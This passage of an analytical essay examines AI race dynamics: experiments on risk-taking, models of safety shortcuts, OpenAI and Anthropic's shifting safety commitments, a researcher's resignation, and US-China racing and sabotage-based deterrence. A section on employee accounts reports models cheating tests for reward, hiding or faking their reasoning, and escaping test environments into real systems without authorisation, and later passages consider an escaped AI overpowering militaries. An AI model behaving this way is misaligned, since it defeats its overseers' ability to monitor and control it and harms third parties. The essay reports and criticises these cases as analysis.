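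The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe moves 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the 10% group and the others were no longer statistically significant.

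The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, though exploratory searches are more likely to turn up coincidences. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. For a player who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move next (p = 0.001). The odds rose by only about a third (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

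The evidence on falling behind is too weak to support the paper's title. After rounds in which both players had played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to play unsafe.

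Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks than they would alone. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so some people would probably have chosen them without a race. The stakes were only a few pounds. A setback hurt the player who had taken the risk but not the loser of the race, whereas igniting the atmosphere in 1945 would have killed everyone. The players also had no reason to think that the result would be permanent or that only they could be trusted to win, so the experiment did not test the effect of believing in a decisive moment.

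In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and found no common strategy among them. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as stand-ins for people.

### Contests and deadlines

Older experiments on contests somewhat better support the idea that fear of losing leads people to take risks. In a review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the rules, and few of these experiments model a repeated technology race in which the danger from risky moves accumulates.

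A short window might also distort people's judgement even when they have no rival. Researchers have tested this by giving people a few seconds to choose between gambles, but the results conflict, and no general effect of deadlines on risk-taking has replicated reliably. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, most studies found that time pressure makes people take more risks when they stand to gain. But one study it covers found that people became more cautious about losses. In another, which used a version of blackjack, time pressure made players more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, a later gambling experiment, also calls the earlier results "somewhat mixed".

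Even a reliable result would be hard to apply to the historical cases. Someone with three seconds to choose a gamble can't calculate the odds, but Nedelin's commission had a day to think about repairing a fuelled rocket, and NASA had years to test how its cabin would burn. Their problem was which checks they chose to skip, and these experiments don't measure that choice.

### Applying the models to real projects

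The percentages in the models depend on numbers such as µ and e, which nobody has measured for the atomic bomb or for AI, so they are not forecasts. But the models do show that a race can be dangerous even if everyone in it is rational and nobody has misjudged the rival. As with the two railway companies, better intelligence would not be enough. The rivals would also need a way to slow down together and to check that the other side was doing so.

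The models are less useful for defending a particular risk. In the Armstrong model, every cut in safety makes a team faster. In practice, some precautions would have taken little time, such as warning the ranchers near Trinity, and some shortcuts caused delays, as with the R-16. A builder who says a rival leaves no time for a precaution therefore has to show how long the precaution would take and that the delay could change who wins.

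## AI companies and the argument that someone will build it anyway

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic build frontier AI, the most capable models of the time, and some people at both companies think it could one day kill everyone. Both companies justify building it anyway by arguing, in much the same terms, that powerful AI is coming whether or not they take part, that the first builders will influence how it turns out, and that careful people should therefore be among them. Altman's 2015 email to Musk contained an early version of this argument.

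### The argument as its holders give it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough to influence what AGI does to society, and that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI also feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

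With this promise, OpenAI gave up the claim that only it could act well. In the Armstrong model, the promise would mean setting e, the measure of how much a team minds losing, close to zero, which makes a race safer. But OpenAI would judge which rivals were careful enough to qualify and how close they were to building AGI. The promise did not apply to a race against a careless rival, which is the kind people fear most.

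Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, which makes the Claude models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a group that cares about safety has to have large models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it adds, researchers will also need to experiment on them to prove it.

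Anthropic acknowledged that research of this kind might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". By its own account, its first attempt to balance these risks was to train the first Claude in the spring of 2022, keep it for safety research, and begin releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

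By January 2026 the argument was part of a document that Anthropic uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The document describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it allows frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. It also concedes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

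### Whether it is coming regardless

The companies were right to expect rapid progress. In 2023 Anthropic thought AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) writes that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude in 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

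But fast progress does not show that AI would have come just as fast without these companies. Anthropic says members of its founding team worked out in 2019 that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models. They did a good deal to bring about the future they now call unavoidable. Someone else would probably have found the same pattern, but perhaps some years later, and safety researchers could have used those years. The argument that someone will build it anyway works only if they would build it at about the same time.

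The argument that someone will build it anyway is stronger when a substitute already exists. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Something similar happened in 2022, when Anthropic held Claude back and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. When several companies can make a product, a buyer will not wait long for a reluctant one. The argument is weaker for the next, more powerful model, because only a few companies can afford to build it, and each one that stayed out would remove a sizeable part of the effort.

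### Whether one more careful company helps

Suppose that without Anthropic, the company that wins the race would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company, with a 10% chance, now joins and has one chance in four of winning. The overall risk is then

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%,

so joining makes the world a little safer. But if the new competitor makes the others hurry, and their risk rises from 20% to 24%, the total becomes 20.5% and everyone would have been better off if the careful company had stayed out. The gain disappears once the others' risk passes about 23.3%. If instead they copy the newcomer's safety methods and their risk falls to 18%, the total drops to 16%.

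These figures are invented, but they show that a company can be twice as careful as its rivals and still do harm by joining the race. Because it has only one chance in four of winning, its effect on the other companies matters more than its own caution.

There is little direct evidence on how much a newcomer speeds up the rest. Extra teams made the race more dangerous in the Armstrong model, but they were no more careful than the others. Altman declared a "code red surge" to improve ChatGPT in December 2025, when Axios (2025) reported that he was under pressure from Google, investors and users. Competitors do push each other, but Google was working on AI before OpenAI existed, so this example doesn't show a newcomer speeding up an established company. Investment and computing power in AI also increased greatly while Anthropic was growing, which makes the company's effect on the pace almost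 impossible to isolate.

There is better evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals' safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies with similar policies and notes that the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, but it was first, and the others copied a policy that existed only because a frontier company had written it.

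It is also hard to know which company is more careful. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of their usual roles. A company's reputation from 2021 is weak evidence of how it behaves in 2026, though one episode doesn't make OpenAI the safer company.

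In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's founding case, Matuschak objected that the company had said nothing about incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that anyone who claims they will resist needs to explain how. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. They later copied some of Anthropic's policies, which partly answers that question. On incentives, Askell and colleagues now name competition and commercial pressure among the conditions that affect their work, but acknowledging these pressures doesn't limit them.

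### OpenAI's changing commitments

According to The Decoder, news reports shortly before OpenAI updated its safety framework in mid-April 2025 said that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A shorter review need not be worse if software can quickly do what once took people weeks. But competition is also an obvious explanation, because OpenAI chose how often to release models, and a company with no rivals could have left more time between them.

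OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced new rules for handling dangerous capabilities, explicitly links those rules to rivals' behavior. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

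The reasoning behind this is sensible. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, keeping the same help out of ChatGPT prevents much less harm. But if every company adopts the rule, the least careful developer sets the standard, the others stay a little above it, and each can truthfully report that its own change added hardly any risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after it appeared. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on the advice of their own safety staff, so no one outside the company would decide whether the four conditions had been met.

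OpenAI's older promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it has also faded. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way OpenAI kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not mention it. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger this or offer to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treats the omission as the end of the promise. That may go too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But a company that meant to keep the promise would have good reason to repeat it as AGI came closer.

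The change is partly for the better. Altman now writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", which comes close to rejecting the claim that only one's own lab can act well. Desmarais also quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Sharing it widely would make a lasting monopoly less likely, but would not slow the race to build it.

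Two other changes at OpenAI are harder to interpret, because neither proves that anyone tested a model less carefully. The company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). It also dissolved its mission alignment team, which was meant to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone (Axios, 2026, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*).

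### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to have certain safeguards ready before its models reached each new level of capability. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company cannot do so. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no pledge to pause.

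Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. It added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

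According to Semafor, an executive gave TIME a blunter reason, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These difficulties are real, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could have hidden them by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, an option it rejected. But the pledge was meant for the case in which adequate safeguards were out of reach, and Anthropic dropped it as that case approached. Its uncertainty about the thresholds could equally be a reason to stop. Semafor describes the old rule as letting a model past the threshold go ahead only if Anthropic was certain it would be safe, and an ambiguous test result doesn't provide that certainty. Dropping the rule shifted the burden of proof away from showing that a model is safe, much as NASA's managers shifted it before the Challenger launch.

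A pledge can also do some good before anyone has to carry it out, if it persuades rivals to slow down too, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It can't have this effect if the firm will abandon it when rivals keep going. But if Anthropic's rivals would have used its pause to overtake it, the pledge was worth little, and Anthropic may have known them well enough to judge whether they would.

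Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report. They get access and can publish criticism but cannot delay a model, so they are a partial outside check of the kind that Congress created for NASA. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, as every company is. A promise to stop at a stated point is more useful to outsiders, because they can tell when the company has broken it.

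The same change log contains an earlier, smaller retreat. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and nothing in the log connects it with competitors. The revision still shows that a company that writes its own rules can change one at about the time the rule takes effect.

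### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

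According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. At Anthropic, Coxon wrote, people believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In his view, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

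That is a decisive-moment belief, described by someone who had worked among people who held it. Unlike Rotblat, who had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, Coxon could explain himself publicly, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from current models low.

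Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times the three in a million that Compton supposedly set as his limit for the atomic bomb. But Compton's figure concerned one project, whereas Hubinger was estimating the danger from everybody's AI. Judging his decision to stay at Anthropic requires knowing how the company's existence changes that danger. If the danger is 12% with Anthropic and 15% without it, staying is defensible, even though both numbers are dreadful, but if it is only 10% without Anthropic, he should leave. Neither Hubinger nor Coxon gave a number for the danger without Anthropic, and their disagreement seems to depend on it.

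Even if the answer is favourable, the eight billion people exposed to the risk that Hubinger puts at 10% did not consent to Anthropic taking it on their behalf. His candour at least lets them know about it, whereas the ranchers near the Trinity test were not told of the risk to them.

Other researchers shared Coxon's concern. One of them, Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Like Coxon, he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

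### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide it or produce a misleading version.

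Some of these people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the implications of a release feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark about seniority, although he may have meant senior researchers, not executives.

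Two dozen sources cannot show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence for their account is public. That summer both companies had announced that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. One of these attacks hit Hugging Face, an AI company that had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

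OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff at both companies were debating whether to withhold models from the public. Doing so would keep the models away from criminals, but the company could still use them to build the next generation, and outsiders would know even less about what it had.

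### Belief, profit and self-justification

Sceptics suspect that AI companies' warnings about human extinction are advertising, meant to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes. The timing gives this suspicion some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that business was growing fast while assuring governments that the models were not too dangerous. Altman's principles also attribute OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity. In The Decoder's reading, the whole document also serves to justify business decisions.

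Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, which could be true even if they helped sales. Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up a career to make it. A company about to list its shares does not usually want its head of alignment research to announce that it has no plan for its main safety problem. Mills's sources wanted their companies to hold products back, which would reduce sales. This is good evidence that they are sincere, as it was for the RAND analysts who declined their pensions, but weak evidence that the danger is as large as they think.

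Sincere belief and commercial motive are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same decisions. If commercial success is central to the mission, as Askell and colleagues write, almost any profitable step serves the mission. Decisions in which safety costs money help tell the two motives apart. Anthropic held back the first Claude and gave up its Defense Department business. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, although by early September it was preparing a broad release of Astra. These sacrifices count against a purely commercial explanation, but they were modest for people who think extinction is a real possibility.

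The companies can reply that a larger sacrifice would be pointless because a rival would take their place. A greedy company could say this as easily as a sincere one, so the useful evidence is whether the company tested the claim. A company that stayed in the race only because of its rivals would want to know how far behind they were, how long a given precaution would take, and whether the delay would let anyone overtake it. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement gives no such estimate, and in its 2025 provision OpenAI promises only to confirm that the risks have changed.

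Self-justification is the hardest to detect, because people who talk themselves into something believe it. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". One warning sign is that people expand their reasons to fit a conclusion they have already reached. Anthropic first argued that it needed models near the frontier for research. That does not explain why it should be one of the three most capable AI companies in the world, as Stanciuc now ranks it, but its later argument about commercial success and influence does. Anthropic may have learned that a small laboratory has little influence, but a company that had drifted into racing would have found the same argument attractive.

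A stopping rule written in advance would help to tell these apart. In 2023 Anthropic said it would assume that alignment might be unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise. If alignment did prove unsolvable, it would "sound the alarm" and try to help prevent the development of dangerous AI. It did not say what evidence would lead it to sound the alarm, so nobody can tell whether Hubinger's reply to Coxon was that alarm or one employee's opinion.

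People who build AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a limit that binds everyone. At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times. Signers risk little while no government is offering to enforce a slowdown. A company's response to a specific law that would delay its next model would be much better evidence of whether it welcomes such a limit.

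## The United States, China and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

When AI companies tell the US government that someone else will build powerful AI anyway, they usually mean China. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and cited the country in support of every proposal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Others have even asked the government for a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

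Those who call for a race assume that the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the call to race but explain the reasoning behind it. AGI could do most human work, so a state with enough computers would gain a vast workforce of scientists and engineers. Faster research would make the state richer and give it better weapons, perhaps including a way to find the submarines and missiles that its rivals need for nuclear retaliation. The same AI could also design better AI, so a small lead might grow quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

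### From an essay to the AI Action Plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter summaries reproduced by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported, and the analysts at RAND had felt much the same about Soviet missiles.

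Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. The fund suggests he believes his forecast, but it also means he profits if others act on it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar case that November. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. When Axios (2025) asked what this would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies and said the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

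In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. But several administration officials doubted that AGI was near. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. The plan called for faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations and wide adoption of American products.

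The administration also decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. A state that expects a decisive weapon keeps the materials for itself, which is why Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium. By that test, the United States was competing for customers rather than sprinting to AGI.

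### The case for racing

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they state the case for it fairly in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that, if they stop, China will build it instead and either lose control or dominate everyone else. If they think these outcomes are equally bad, they should go ahead, and they can reach this conclusion without being careless about the danger.

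Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a large lead can "cash in" part of it to make its AI safe. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months, but one that is two weeks ahead can't. The Armstrong model supports him, since in it a leader who is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still beat a reckless rival.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related argument in September 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises it. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that if those projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Many supporters of racing also fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

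Delaying AGI also has drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that it might cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of waiting postpones those benefits. Safety researchers may also need powerful models to study, in which case slowing AI would slow their work. Nobody can rule out a secret Chinese project either, and the physicists of 1939 were right to start work without having seen a German bomb programme.

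### A lead worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions about superintelligence used to justify a race, but argue that these assumptions make a race too dangerous to start. If an American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders have a strong reason to stop it first. They could steal the model, sabotage the project or attack the data centres.

The two authors see only three ways to avoid this. Chinese leaders might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but spies could watch its power supply, its chips and its staff. Or China might hold off because it expected to win. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead that gave it time to work on safety.

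This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead large enough to allow time for caution is also large enough to provoke an attack. In the example above, going ahead was better by ten percentage points, but if the project also added a 10% chance of a ruinous war, that would erase the advantage.

An attack is far from certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but left it alone. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Levy's argument about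 declining powers gives this some support.

Theft is more likely than war and could by itself cancel the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security in which only the top level protects against the most capable state hackers. In 2025 experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner himself predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within two years. If China can copy whatever America builds, an American sprint also speeds up China's progress.

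A decisive lead would also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too if it escaped. To be decisive, it would have to improve faster than rivals could follow, which would leave the least time to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. That weakens the argument that safety research benefits from rapid progress.

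Even if the project succeeded, a few officials or executives would control a system stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, particularly if the government had built the system quickly and in secret. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

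Supporters of racing could make the more modest claim that the lead would be valuable but not decisive. There are good reasons to think so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A state also needs factories to turn designs into drones. A smaller advantage gives China less reason to attack, but it also makes coming second less terrible, so the United States should accept much less danger to avoid coming second. The strongest case for racing therefore depends on a belief that also gives China the strongest reason to stop the United States.

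### What each side would prefer

Whether two states can avoid a race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the usual view among racers, that the states face a prisoner's dilemma like the two railway companies', and revise the ranking based on their own arguments. Katzke and Futerman propose a different ranking. The figures show how good each outcome is for one state.

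| Outcome | Racer's view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, whereas supporters of racing think it is better to race whatever the rival does. By Katzke and Futerman's figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

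Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from their revised figures that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is only just true. Racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their case depends on a further claim, that an American sprint would make a Chinese one more likely. If an American sprint made a Chinese one certain, racing would have a payoff of 1, and holding back would be better if there were more than a one in three chance that China would hold back too.

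None of these figures are measurements, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look at their order, not their exact values. In practice, a state would need to check what its rival was doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since companies are trying to build superintelligence while selling AI products along the way.

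### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to prevent a race without relying on trust. One of them, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Yet in the paper they wrote that year, he and his colleagues argue against a Manhattan Project. They expect that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait for the result.

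Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that if it tried to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Rivals might begin with spying and hidden sabotage of training, then launch open cyberattacks on the power or cooling systems, and fire missiles at the data centres only as a last resort. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stalemate already exists by default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

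They fear that without it, officials who saw defeat as unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". They want the limit to stay close to the three in a million that Compton supposedly set.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure that this kind of deterrence would be safer than a race. If companies learned to keep hackers out, only the threat of missiles would be left. Threatening sabotage would at best delay AI development, because sabotage can't stop people from finding better algorithms, and eventually a state might not need a large data centre.

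It also requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence. Before they had good satellite coverage, American agencies could not agree on how many large missiles the Soviets had. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. A government might bomb an ordinary data centre after mistaking it for the one about to produce superintelligence.

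### Whether China is sprinting

Chinese companies are competing with American ones. In April 2026, Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's latest model three to six months behind its American equivalent. The gap is probably larger, because American companies have stronger unreleased models.

China also seems to have much less computing power. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips that AI models need, according to Modern Diplomacy. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer of these chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale and AGI. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions vary and the number of data centres is a poor measure of the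 chips inside them.

Following is easier than leading, which may explain how Chinese companies lag by only a few months with so much less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that a company can train its model on the answers of a rival's better one. To the extent that Chinese companies do this, their progress depends partly on American progress. A small gap in products is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. The gap does mean that Aschenbrenner's healthy lead is small, at least in public models. On the April estimate, the United States could pause for three to six months at most before losing it.

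The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through industry and help with an ageing population. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, inventions that many countries shared.

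Plans are weak evidence on their own. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge arsenal. China's spending is more informative. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which would make little sense if they saw them as a decisive weapon. American and British physicists, by contrast, stopped publishing once they thought an atomic bomb was likely.

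Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has warned about this kind of mistake for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave examined how even talk of a race might encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and argued that the real race to AGI was between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

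According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

The sceptics are less independent of one another than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, takes the race more seriously and describes a "barely controlled" contest between the two superpowers. But his main complaint is that nobody regulates it, which could be true even if neither government were sprinting. The counts of data centres come from other sources and also support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

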